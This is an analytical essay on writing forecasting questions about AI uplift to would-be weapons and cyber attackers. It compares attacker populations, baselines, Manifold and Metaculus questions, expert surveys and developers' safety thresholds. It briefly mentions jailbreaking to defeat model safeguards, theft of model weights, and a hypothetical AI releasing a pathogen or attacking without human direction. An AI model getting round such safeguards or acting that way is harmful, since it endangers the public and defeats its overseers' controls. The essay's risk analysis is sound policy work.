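# Naming the Attacker in Forecasting Questions About AI Uplift

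## What does an AI uplift question measure, and why must it name an attacker?

AI uplift is how much access to artificial intelligence changes an actor's chance of success, or their performance on a task, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is what the actor would have had without the AI, such as an internet search engine or the software of a particular year. In AI safety, the term usually concerns misuse, specifically whether AI makes people better able to build biological or chemical weapons or break into computer systems. AI companies test for uplift before they release a model, and forecasters try to estimate how likely it is.

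A forecasting question, such as "Will AI give significant uplift to bioweapon attackers by 2028?", asks how likely a stated event is by a stated date. When the date arrives, a person or body called the resolver must declare the answer yes or no by applying written rules called the resolution criteria. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, published by the public forecasting platform Metaculus, reserves the resolver's job for the platform's administrators and asks question writers to leave them little discretion. It also recommends checking that a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the event happened, a test it credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock.

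The bioweapon question fails that check. Suppose the clairvoyant sees students with no laboratory experience use a chatbot to finish a harmless exercise that most of their classmates, who have only a search engine, fail to finish. A government weapons laboratory tries the same chatbot and learns nothing new, and nobody carries out a biological attack. The clairvoyant knows every fact but still cannot answer, because the question does not specify whose uplift counts or whether a student's exercise is evidence about an attacker. It also sets no number for "significant". Company policies have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, points to a threshold based on "material uplift" that does not define how much uplift is material. The date in the question is also ambiguous, since "by 2028" could mean the first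 day of that year or the last.

A forecasting question can have clear rules and still miss what the asker cares about. Gil, in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, calls such questions misaligned, to distinguish them from ambiguous ones. Gil's example is a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the question resolved as no because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which would not give it.

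Nobody can run a real weapons attack as an experiment, so questions about weapons have to rely on a proxy, a measurable result such as a test score or a laboratory task that stands in for the attack. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn that performance on proxies does not always predict what happens in real settings. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) identifies a large gap between describing a dangerous design with an AI's help and executing it in the laboratory, and trials so far have found clearer gains on the computer than in the laboratory. The volunteers who take the test also stand in for the attacker. A score from second-year undergraduates is evidence about people like them, and how well it applies to anyone else needs a separate argument.

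### Difference and ratio

Let *g* be an attacker population, meaning the set of people or organisations a question is about. Let p₀(g) be the chance that an attempt by a member of *g* succeeds at baseline, and p₁(g) the chance with AI. Uplift then has two common measures:

- difference: p₁(g) − p₀(g)
- ratio: p₁(g) / p₀(g)

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio, partly because it has no units and so can be compared across tasks that are scored differently. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, states its main threshold in percentage points.

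Whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference can change which attacker appears to gain more from AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1% and a trained scientist's from 20% to 30%. The novice gains more by ratio (10 versus 1.5), but the scientist gains more by difference (10 percentage points versus 0.09).

Published estimates show the same pattern. Righetti considers a hypothetical future AI that can coach people through the laboratory work and operational planning of an attack, and guesses what share of each group could synthesise a virus in a laboratory with and without the AI. The last three columns below are calculated from those guesses.

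| Group | People | Baseline | With AI | Difference | Ratio | Extra people able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2 | 30,000 |
| Science and engineering bachelors | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 10 points | 11 | 2 million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points | 10 | 1.8 million |

Which group AI helps most depends on how the gain is measured. The PhDs gain most by difference, while people with bachelor's degrees gain most by ratio and by headcount, though by headcount they barely beat a group whose members gained less than a point each. These figures are one researcher's judgements about a system that did not yet exist, and being able to make a virus is well short of carrying out an attack.

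The difference is the useful quantity for estimating how many successful attacks to expect, because it can be multiplied by the number of attempts. With the invented numbers, a thousand attempts by novices would produce 0.9 extra successes on average, and ten attempts by trained scientists would produce one. The ratio describes how much a group's own chance of success has changed relative to its baseline, but it is sensitive to small changes in the baseline when the baseline is tiny. If the novice's true baseline were 0.005% instead of 0.01%, the ratio would double to 20, while the difference would rise only from 0.09 to 0.095 percentage points.

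The ratio becomes infinite when the baseline is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues interpret this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that AI has turned someone incapable into a viable threat. That seems right if the true baseline is zero, but a small trial in which no control participant succeeds does not establish that. A single lucky success in the control group would make the ratio finite.

Both measures also assume that *g* contains the same actors before and after. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which models cyberattacks, assumes that AI draws lower-skilled newcomers toward elite intrusions, where most of them fail. Suppose ten skilled crews each make one attempt with a 50% chance of success. AI raises their chance to 60% and attracts ninety amateurs, who also make one attempt each and succeed 2% of the time. The average success rate falls from 50% to 7.8%, even though every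 crew improved, and the expected number of successful attacks rises from 5 to 7.8. A question about "attackers" in general could therefore resolve as negative uplift even though successful attacks increased. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, avoid this problem by separately estimating the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage.

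### What fixes a population

To say who *g* is, an author has to specify training, money, team size, time, access to materials, access to models, and intent. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, grades an attacker on six attributes that cover all of these except intent. Prior knowledge ranges from none, through the ability to follow a protocol, to intuitive mastery. Money ranges from under $1,000 to more than $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. Teams range from a cluster of up to four people who do everything themselves to an institution of a hundred or more whose knowledge survives the departure of any one member. Access to materials starts with what the public can buy and extends to privileged use of somebody else's laboratory, then to the attacker's own facilities. Zhang grades access to AI by skill,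 from attackers who can only use a consumer chatbot, to those who can run a downloadable model themselves, to the few who can retrain one.

Intent belongs on the list because it determines how many of the people who could attempt an attack would do so. Righetti guesses that about 0.3 in every million laboratory-biology PhDs would try to make a virus in a given year, compared with 0.01 in every million people in his least trained group.

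Zhang's grades allow 12,500 different attacker profiles, not counting intent. That is too many to write a question for each, but four standard profiles can represent most of the range. Righetti's team sizes and budgets, together with Zhang's attributes, roughly describe these four. The entries for time, models and intent are only typical.

| | Lone novice | Trained graduate | Established terrorist group | State program |
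|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No hands-on training in the field | Graduate-level, perhaps not in the exact task | Mixed, up to tens of PhDs | Many specialists |
| Team | 1 to 5 people | 1 to 5 people | Dozens | 100 or more |
| Money | $10,000 to $1 million | $10,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $100 million | $10 million to $10 billion |
| Time | Weeks or months | Months | Months or years | Years |
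| Materials | Home set-up, public suppliers | Possibly a university laboratory | Its own modest facility | Purpose-built facilities |
| Models | Consumer chatbots | Consumer chatbots | Models it runs itself | Models it can retrain or build |
| Intent | Grievance or ideology | Grievance or ideology | A shared cause | Government policy |

A novice lacks nearly everything an attack requires, and AI can supply only some of it. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, judge that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while inexperience and the physical work still hold them back. A chatbot can explain a technique, but the novice still has to practise it and is poorly equipped to notice when the explanation is wrong.

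The trained graduate already has the background knowledge. Zhang gives the example of a radicalised microbiologist with a shared university laboratory, several months and almost no money. AI would be of little use to this person as a textbook but might be of real use as a planner and collaborator. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. If so, uplift rises between novices and people with basic training, contrary to the common assumption that it shrinks steadily as expertise grows.

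An established group has people, premises and money, but may lack a particular kind of specialist it cannot easily advertise for. Righetti cites an estimate that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack, spent roughly $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. AI could fill part of that gap in expertise, and the group has the people and equipment to act on the advice. A state program already employs specialists, so AI could instead add speed, breadth, and perhaps help with designs that nobody has made before.

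In cyber operations, it is even less clear which attackers AI helps most. Murray and colleagues built nine models of attacks by actors ranging from amateurs to state-level operators, and found no consistent tendency for AI to help the weaker or the stronger ones more. The inputs are estimates from experts and from language models playing experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their finding is therefore a reason to be cautious about the intuitive ordering, but it does not refute it.

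The four labels don't have exact boundaries. Righetti's "non-expert" may hold an undergraduate degree. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights, required its biology non-experts to have passed at least one relevant college course and excluded anyone with a biology degree. A new biology graduate is therefore a non-expert by Righetti's definition but too qualified to be one in the study. Some attackers fit none of the four labels. Chan and colleagues single out insiders, who can bypass the verification and monitoring that would stop an outsider.

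### Why the baseline belongs to the population

If an AI correctly answers a difficult question about a failed experiment, the answer may keep a novice who had nobody else to ask from giving up. In a state program, a colleague already knew the answer. The AI's answer is identical in both cases, but the uplift differs because p₀ differs.

The baseline also limits uplift, because no chance of success can exceed 100%. A state program that already succeeds 80% of the time can gain at most 20 points, or a ratio of 1.25, however good the AI becomes, while a novice who starts at 0.01% could improve by a ratio of up to 10,000. Chan and colleagues expect states to receive less relative uplift, but add that even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines them with specialist staff and advanced infrastructure. Baselines differ by task, so the same program might start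 close to zero for an agent that does not yet exist, and AI would have far more room to help.

Studies use different baselines. Gupta and colleagues gave their control groups a conventional search engine. Murray and colleagues, following the companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), start from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Either baseline is defensible for a lone novice, but neither describes a state program, where staff can already consult many colleagues. A trial that gives individual PhDs a search engine measures what AI adds to a PhD working alone. Zhang uses the phrase "measuring a delta against a different zero" for comparing results that assume different attackers.

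The baseline for measuring uplift also changes over time. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 researchers experienced in uplift trials, lists shifting baselines among the threats to applying a result to new settings. By 2028 a novice's ordinary tools will include several years' worth of older AI models, some of which anyone can download and no company can withdraw. A new model might then add little to what the novice already has, even though AI as a whole has added a great deal. "Uplift by 2028" could mean the uplift from the new model or from AI as a whole. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting AI safety tests, asks developers to state the threat model behind a test and describe the people who supplied any human baseline. A resolver would need roughly the same information.

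If a question doesn't name the attacker, two careful resolvers could reach different answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models might help novices make weapons. The same report describes substantial uncertainty about the effect on overall risk, since novices may still be unable to get equipment and regulated materials or carry out difficult procedures. A resolver thinking of novices might answer yes because of the developers' precautions, while one thinking of state programs could accept the whole report and find it irrelevant to the question.

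## How does the wording of a forecasting question select a population?

Few question writers specify an attacker's training, money and team size, but their rules still determine whose results count, in four main ways. A question can name a population, such as "non-experts". It can depend on a test, which makes the people who take the test the population. It can count an outcome, such as an epidemic, regardless of who causes it. Or it can adopt another organization's threshold, along with the attacker that organization had in mind. When a question combines these methods, as many do, the attacker in its title may not be the one whose results decide the answer.

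Several public questions on AI uplift are on Manifold, a prediction market where users bet play money and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability. Any user can write a question, and the writer usually resolves it, so loose wording leaves more to one person's judgement than it would on Metaculus.

### Naming the attacker

Manifold's *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* concerns "high-school educated people" and runs to the end of 2029. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The title is unusually specific, but the criteria are looser. Any one of five kinds of evidence is enough for a yes:

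- a government study, or an official exercise in which testers play the attacker, that shows a gain for "high-school educated individuals"
- a statement from an official AI safety institute, an industry forum or the International AI Safety Report that AI has materially lowered barriers for "non-expert individuals"
- a peer-reviewed study that shows uplift for "non-experts"
- a documented attack or foiled attempt, with material help from AI, by someone with "no post-secondary STEM education"
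- new regulations that cite the risk from "non-expert actors"

A history graduate could satisfy the rule about incidents despite having more than a high-school education. The biology non-experts in Gupta and colleagues' study had all passed a relevant college course, so a similar study in a prestigious journal might resolve a question about people who never went to college. The rule about regulations doesn't require uplift, since a government can regulate as a precaution. The question's title gives the narrowest description, but meeting any one item is enough, so the loosest description on the list determines the answer.

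A different problem affects Manifold's *[Carlini questions] AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk*, which names "non-expert humans". It sets a high bar for help, so a model that finds textbooks a little faster than a search engine doesn't count. But the full text accepts help with any one of sophisticated cyberattacks, biological or nuclear weapons, or other severe harm. An AI that helps amateurs break into computers could therefore resolve a question whose title mentions only CBRN risk. Who counts as a non-expert also depends on the type of harm, because a professional programmer is an expert in one of these fields but not in the others.

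The same forecaster can give different answers depending on which attacker a question names. In the median timeline in *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, AI could already support experts in acquiring and deploying biological weapons, but would not be able to support novices in the same way until late 2025. A forecaster with that timeline would have expected a question with a mid-2025 deadline to resolve yes for experts and no for novices.

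### Letting a test choose the population

Manifold's *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access* asks about access to pandemic agents. LLMs (large language models) are the kind of AI behind chatbots, and closed-source models are those their developers don't publish for download. The question builds on two studies from early 2024, one by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and one by RAND, a US research organisation. Both compared people who had an AI model with people who did not, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. Access here means a theoretical plan that biologists consider workable, and participants don't have to acquire anything. The question resolves yes if "a similar report" finds that participants with a model get "far easier access" than those without, no if such a report finds little change, and not applicable if no similar report appears.

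The attacker therefore depends on how "similar" is read, and the two studies tested different groups. OpenAI recruited both biologists with doctorates and students, while RAND put people of mixed backgrounds into small planning teams. A new study of either doctoral biologists or students alone would resemble part of the OpenAI study, so the question's population becomes whichever group the next researchers happen to recruit.

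One trader argued that OpenAI's safety report on the o1 models already contained enough evidence to resolve the question as yes. Biologists with PhDs had compared the models' answers to long questions about biological risks with answers from human experts, and rated o1-preview's as more accurate 72% of the time. OpenAI concluded that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but could not enable non-experts to do so, because they would lack the hands-on skills. The trader suggested that uplift for experts might be enough for a yes, and expected evidence of uplift for non-experts within a year.

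The argument is weak on one point, because the evaluation compared an AI's answers with experts' answers and had no participants who used the model. Giving better answers than an expert is evidence of the AI's knowledge, but it doesn't measure how much anyone gains from using it. The trader also took the bar to be a statistically significant advantage, which is lower than "far easier access". Counting experts was reasonable, though, because the OpenAI conclusion quoted in the question was about experts. The price was 63% in April 2025. The author promised to consult two named people in ambiguous cases and follow the majority, which is fair but still leaves three people to decide for themselves whose access matters.

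### Counting an outcome whoever causes it

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting platform, does not specify an attacker in *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (2025). The question counts major outbreaks among people, animals or plants before 2030, whether the release is "accidental (such as a lab incident) or intentional" and whether the perpetrator is a state or a non-state actor.

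Even so, the rules exclude some attackers. Only an engineered pathogen counts, not one that already exists in the same form outside a laboratory. Someone who grew and released a natural bacterium could cause a disaster without affecting the answer, so the question mostly covers people with the skill to engineer a pathogen. The criteria also don't mention AI, so a yes would show that an outbreak had happened but not whether AI had helped anyone.

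Manifold's *Will an AI system design a pathogen* makes AI part of the outcome and names no human attacker. The question resolves yes if an AI-designed pathogen leads the World Health Organization to declare an emergency by the end of July 2030. One trader gave a 90% chance that AI designs a pathogen with substantial human input, 10% that it escapes from a laboratory and 50% that it then spreads far enough, for a combined 4.5%. This is a sensible answer to the question as written, but it covers only accidents and doesn't measure the risk from terrorists.

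Forecasting questions can also count outcomes separately for each type of perpetrator. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, and 14 specialists in biological risk. They forecast the number of bioweapon attacks by 2050 in four separate questions, covering state and non-state actors at two levels of deaths. Williams gives the medians in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, but the post's summary table combines state and non-state actors.

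| Deaths per event | Forecasters | Non-state | State | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Biorisk experts | 2 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | Superforecasters | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 100,000 | Biorisk experts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | Superforecasters | 0.038 | 0.15 | 0.188 |

These figures are expected numbers of events, so adding them gives a meaningful total, but that total doesn't show how the mix of attackers changes with the number of deaths. Superforecasters expected as many attacks from states as from non-state actors at the lower level of deaths, but about four times as many from states as from non-state actors at the higher level. Raising the number of deaths in a question can therefore change its main attacker even if the wording about actors stays the same.

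The non-state share of attacks affects how large AI uplift appears. Suppose AI doubled the number of successful non-state attacks at both levels and left the number of state attacks unchanged. The superforecasters' total would rise by 50% at 1,000 deaths (from 2 to 3) and by 20% at 100,000 (from 0.188 to 0.226). A forecaster who had only the totals could not calculate these increases.

The sum of the medians can also differ from the median of the totals. If three forecasters predict 0, 1 and 3 non-state attacks and, in the same order, 3, 1 and 0 state attacks, both medians are 1 and their sum is 2, but the forecasters' totals are 3, 2 and 3, with a median of 3.

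The experts' forecasts also contain a gap. Their median was zero for bioweapon attacks with 100,000 deaths by 2050, but 3% for an engineered pathogen killing at least a tenth of humanity. Part of the gap may arise because the catastrophe question had a later deadline and only seven experts completed the final survey. Williams suggests that experts may not have connected their overall estimates to specific pathways, or may have had other pathways in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen itself. Forecasts for named attackers add up to the whole risk only if the list of attackers is complete.

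### Deferring to another body's threshold

Some question writers leave the definition of danger to an AI developer. For example, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* depends on whether OpenAI reports a "pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN" by the end of 2025. Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* uses a safety level from Anthropic.

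"Pre-mitigation" means that the score describes the model before OpenAI adds safeguards, so the relevant attacker is someone who can get an unprotected model or defeat the protections. A novice with an ordinary chatbot account may not be able to do either. The word "reported" also excludes any dangerous model that OpenAI did not disclose.

The Anthropic question shows how resolution can go wrong. It defines ASL-3 systems as those that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines or textbooks. Systems with low-level autonomous capabilities also qualify, so the question could resolve yes without considering an attacker. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution, and said it had not determined whether the model had reached the threshold. Some traders objected that protections do not prove capability.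 Another replied that a model is ASL-3 if it needs the precautions. The question resolved yes.

By then Anthropic's policy had tied those protections to help for people with basic technical backgrounds, a population that doesn't appear in the question. The definition the question borrowed had therefore changed to specify an attacker while the question was still open. A question writer who defers to a developer's definition doesn't have to define danger, but this lets the developer change the question's meaning.

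Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*, which runs to the end of 2026, is based on Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It refers vaguely to "rogue actors" and requires an AI that fills in "all the missing pieces", including important low-level details. Which pieces are missing depends on who reads the plan, because a virologist could work from instructions that would leave a beginner stuck. An internal experiment on an unreleased model is enough for a yes, so the AI could qualify before any attacker had access to it. When a user asked how vague company announcements would count, the reply suggested a finding of expert-level knowledge and compared this to Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds.

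| Question | Words that select the attacker | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, high-school education | "high-school educated people" | Naming, with official reports among the evidence |
| Manifold, significant CBRN risk | "non-expert humans" | Naming, with developers' reports as evidence |
| Manifold, pandemic agents | "a similar report" | Test participants |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, engineered outbreak | "state or non-state actor" | Any cause |
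| Manifold, AI-designed pathogen | None | Any cause |
| Metaculus, OpenAI score | "High or higher on CBRN" | Deferral |
| Manifold, Anthropic level | "ASL-3" | Deferral |
| Manifold, end-to-end plan | "rogue actors" | Vague naming, with developers' thresholds as a guide |

Five of these eight questions depend at least partly on what a developer or official body reports. Those five include the only two questions that name a human population with any precision. Developers' ideas about attackers therefore influence many forecasts that don't seem to be about company policy.

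### When the condition and the outcome have different attackers

A conditional forecast estimates how likely one event is if another happens, and the descriptions of the two events can select different populations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the largest survey of expert views on AI and bioweapons at the time, is an example. It collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet lab (hands-on laboratory) biology. The institute recruited the experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a professional consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks.

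Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then revised the estimate under thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities. One was that AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In other scenarios, AI had enabled 10% or 50% of "non-experts" to synthesise live influenza virus.

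| Condition | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. The two kinds of protection brought the experts' estimate back close to the baseline in the 10% scenario as well. The protections on AI were keeping models closed and defending them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

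The influenza condition specifies non-experts, but the outcome could be caused by anyone, including a lone graduate, a terrorist group, a state or, on a natural reading of "human-caused", a careless laboratory. In a follow-up survey reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues state that the phrase covers accidental release. They again paired a condition about novices with an outcome of any cause when they asked how a future laboratory trial would change the risk. The median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7% assuming that novices with AI did five times as well as novices without it.

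To get from the condition to the outcome, a forecaster needs something like this sum, in which *g* is a group of potential attackers:

annual risk ≈ Σ N(g) × s(g) × a(g) × e(g) + accidents

N is the number of people in the group, and s is the share who can synthesise the virus. Of those, a is the share who would attempt an attack in a given year, and e is the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic of the required size. The influenza condition gives only s, which is 50% for non-experts, so the forecaster has to estimate N, a and e.

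The forecast depends heavily on how many people count as non-experts. If they are the 20 million people with science and engineering degrees in Righetti's model, the condition makes 10 million people capable. If one in a hundred million of these tries each year, and a tenth of attempts succeed, the annual risk from this group is about one percentage point, close to the rise in the survey. A forecaster who answers the same question with the same other assumptions, but takes non-experts to be the 200 million people with less training in Righetti's model, gets about ten points.

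A forecaster also has to decide how much such an AI would help everybody else. A system that taught half of all non-experts to make influenza would presumably help people with doctorates too. Righetti makes a similar assumption. He defines his threshold by the gain for people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, but assumes that PhDs would gain too. He does keep the same kind of attacker in both halves of the forecast. His outcome is an epidemic caused by a "lone wolf", meaning one to five people acting without anyone's direction, and he estimates that its annual chance would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI could also help plan the attack. The experts and superforecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. These figures clearly describe lone-wolf attacks, but they aren't directly comparable with the institute's because Righetti counts epidemics from 10,000 deaths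 upward.

The institute's experts were probably thinking mostly of individuals and small groups. Their estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when DNA orders were screened and commercial models had safeguards. These measures mainly obstruct people who depend on outside suppliers and other people's AI, while a state program could make its own DNA and train its own model. If the experts had attributed most of the added risk to states, the estimate should not have fallen so far. The remaining gap of 0.1 points above the 0.3% baseline may understate the risk AI still adds, because the baseline doesn't assume any screening requirement, and screening would also reduce the risk that existed without AI.

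The virology test is harder to interpret. Its median of 1.5% is higher than the 1.25% for a world in which half of non-experts can actually make influenza, even though the latter condition looks more alarming. With 46 respondents, the difference may be noise. Alternatively, the experts may have assumed that an AI with the skills of a top virology team would also help trained scientists and organised groups. The condition specifies the AI's ability but not who uses it, so either reading is possible. Most participants expected AI to reach this level after 2030, but by April 2025 the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team.

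### Five words and their borderline cases

Some terms, such as "novice", can be ambiguous when a resolver has to apply them to a particular person. A computational biologist with a doctorate who has never held a pipette is a novice if the word refers to hands-on training, but an expert if it refers to degrees. A hospital technician who left education at 18 and has grown cell cultures for ten years fits the "high-school educated people" in the Manifold title, but a trial of people like him would provide little evidence about beginners.

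The term "non-expert" also doesn't specify when a person's expertise should be judged. A person with no scientific training might spend a year practising with an AI tutor and then synthesise influenza. She was clearly a non-expert at the start, but by the end she can do something that most biology graduates can't. If a resolver judges her status on the day of the attempt, AI can never enable a non-expert to succeed, because anyone who succeeds is no longer a non-expert. The influenza scenarios make sense only if resolvers classify people by the expertise they had before they used the AI.

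The word "actor" is ambiguous in the case of the 2001 anthrax letters. Investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, of posting them. Righetti counts him as a lone wolf because he was not acting under anyone's direction. But Williams notes that the 2022 tournament defined a non-state actor as one "not directly officially affiliated with any state government". Read literally, that definition excludes Ivins because he worked for a government, yet it would be odd to call the letters a state attack. The definition also covers only individuals, groups and organisations, so it is unclear how to classify an AI that acts without human direction.

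A forecasting question about an "individual or small group" may define the attacker by headcount. Righetti's limit of five excludes Aum Shinrikyo, which had more members than that working on weapons. The same limit includes one person who directs a hundred AI agents and pays a contract laboratory that doesn't know what the work is for. Small groups are usually separated from large ones because they cannot do as much, but this person can do an amount of work closer to an organisation's.

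"Significant" can mean statistically significant or large, and a result can be one without the other. Suppose 20 people in a trial get AI and another 20 do not. Five succeed with AI and one succeeds without it. That is a fivefold gain, but chance could easily produce it, so it would not be statistically significant under a standard test. In a second trial, with 1,000 people in each group, AI raises the success rate from 5% to 8%. That gain is statistically significant, although it is only three percentage points. A resolver who looks for statistical significance would answer yes to the second trial and no to the first, while one who looks for a large effect might do the reverse.

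## Which attackers do AI developers' safety thresholds describe?

AI developers publish safety policies that set capability thresholds, the levels of capability at which they protect a model more heavily. Most thresholds for weapons specify whom the AI would have to help. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a lower threshold for helping people with some technical education who want a known weapon, and a higher one mainly for helping experts who want a new weapon.

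### The lower thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) calls its lower threshold CB-1. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to get and deploy chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) calls its lower level High. A model reaches High in biology if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

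The word "relevant" makes OpenAI's group smaller than Anthropic's. A civil engineer fits Anthropic's example, but a degree in civil engineering is hardly relevant to growing a virus. Neither group includes people whose education ended at high school. A model could cross both thresholds without helping them, so a developer's announcement that its model had crossed one would be weak evidence on Manifold's question about "high-school educated people".

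OpenAI compares the novice's results with what the same person could do with the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Because the baseline year is fixed, uplift can accumulate from one model to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a graduate's chance of success is 1% with the tools of 2021, 6% with the models already on sale and 6.5% with a new model. The new model's developer could correctly announce that it crosses the threshold because its uplift is 5.5 points against the 2021 baseline, even though it adds only half a point over the models already on sale.

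Anthropic's wording of CB-1 gives no baseline year, but its predecessor, CBRN-3 in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), used the online resources of 2023 as the baseline. CBRN-3 also described the attacker more fully, as someone with funding and up to a year to work but no specialised expertise at the start. It covered radiological and nuclear weapons too, and didn't require the weapon to have catastrophic potential. A model that helped a graduate make a crude weapon able to kill a few people might have crossed CBRN-3 but wouldn't cross CB-1.

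Anthropic's 2025 policy was inconsistent about how much help would meet its threshold. Its main table required help with both getting and deploying a weapon, while an appendix required help with obtaining, producing or deploying one. Anthropic also kept confidential its list of the specific capabilities that would lead it to add protections. An outside resolver therefore could not have applied the policy from its text alone.

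Other developers sort attackers differently. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) classifies them by resources and covers low- to medium-resourced actors. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) uses skill instead, and its first level concerns low- and moderate-skill actors. A wealthy amateur might therefore fit Meta's description but not Google's, while a biochemist with no money might fit only Google's. xAI's 2025 framework relies largely on how often a model answers prohibited requests, which can be measured without specifying an attacker. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) refers only to "malicious actors". It covers AI that lowers the barriers for them or increases the damage they could do, so it applies to both novices and experts.

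### The higher thresholds and cyberattacks

Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns a well-resourced team that wants to develop a new weapon. A model crosses it if the team could use the model instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's higher level, Critical, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also reaches that level if it could carry out the whole engineering or production process through connected equipment with no human involved, so this second criterion describes no human attacker.

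| Threshold | Who gets the help | Baseline | Weapon or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | None given | Known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | New weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19 |
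| OpenAI High, biology | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 | Known threats |
| OpenAI Critical, biology | An expert, or nobody if the AI works alone | None given | Highly dangerous new threats, or regulated ones if the AI works alone |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Not named | Existing bottlenecks | Automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Not named | None given | Attacks on well-defended targets without human direction |

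OpenAI's cyber levels describe the target and how much the AI does by itself, but not the user, who could be anyone from a teenager to an intelligence agency. A question about whether AI helps novice hackers can't rely on these levels alone, because a model might reach one without a novice being able to use it well. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, and the 2025 version listed cyber operations only as a capability to keep assessing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the omission odd.

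Some attackers fall between the biological thresholds. Zhang's radicalised microbiologist has too much training to fit CB-1 or OpenAI's High, and too little money to fit CB-2. Aum Shinrikyo had enough money for CB-2, but the sarin it made was a known weapon. A model that crossed CB-1 would presumably help both attackers, although neither company's threshold measures how much. Anthropic's reasoning, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that well-resourced groups could make known weapons anyway, so AI would change little for them. He objects that making the work a lot easier still matters. That seems right, because a group that could make a weapon might not try, or might try and fail.

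Each threshold's protections involve another kind of attacker, someone trying to get past them. For CB-1, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against individual users, relatively small teams and opportunistic theft of model weights (the files containing a trained model). For CB-2, it recommends protections that can withstand well-resourced and well-staffed groups. A state might not need the kind of help CB-2 describes but could still be the most likely to steal the weights. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (a safety report released with the model), Anthropic said a highly sophisticated state actor who made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological abilities without the protections.

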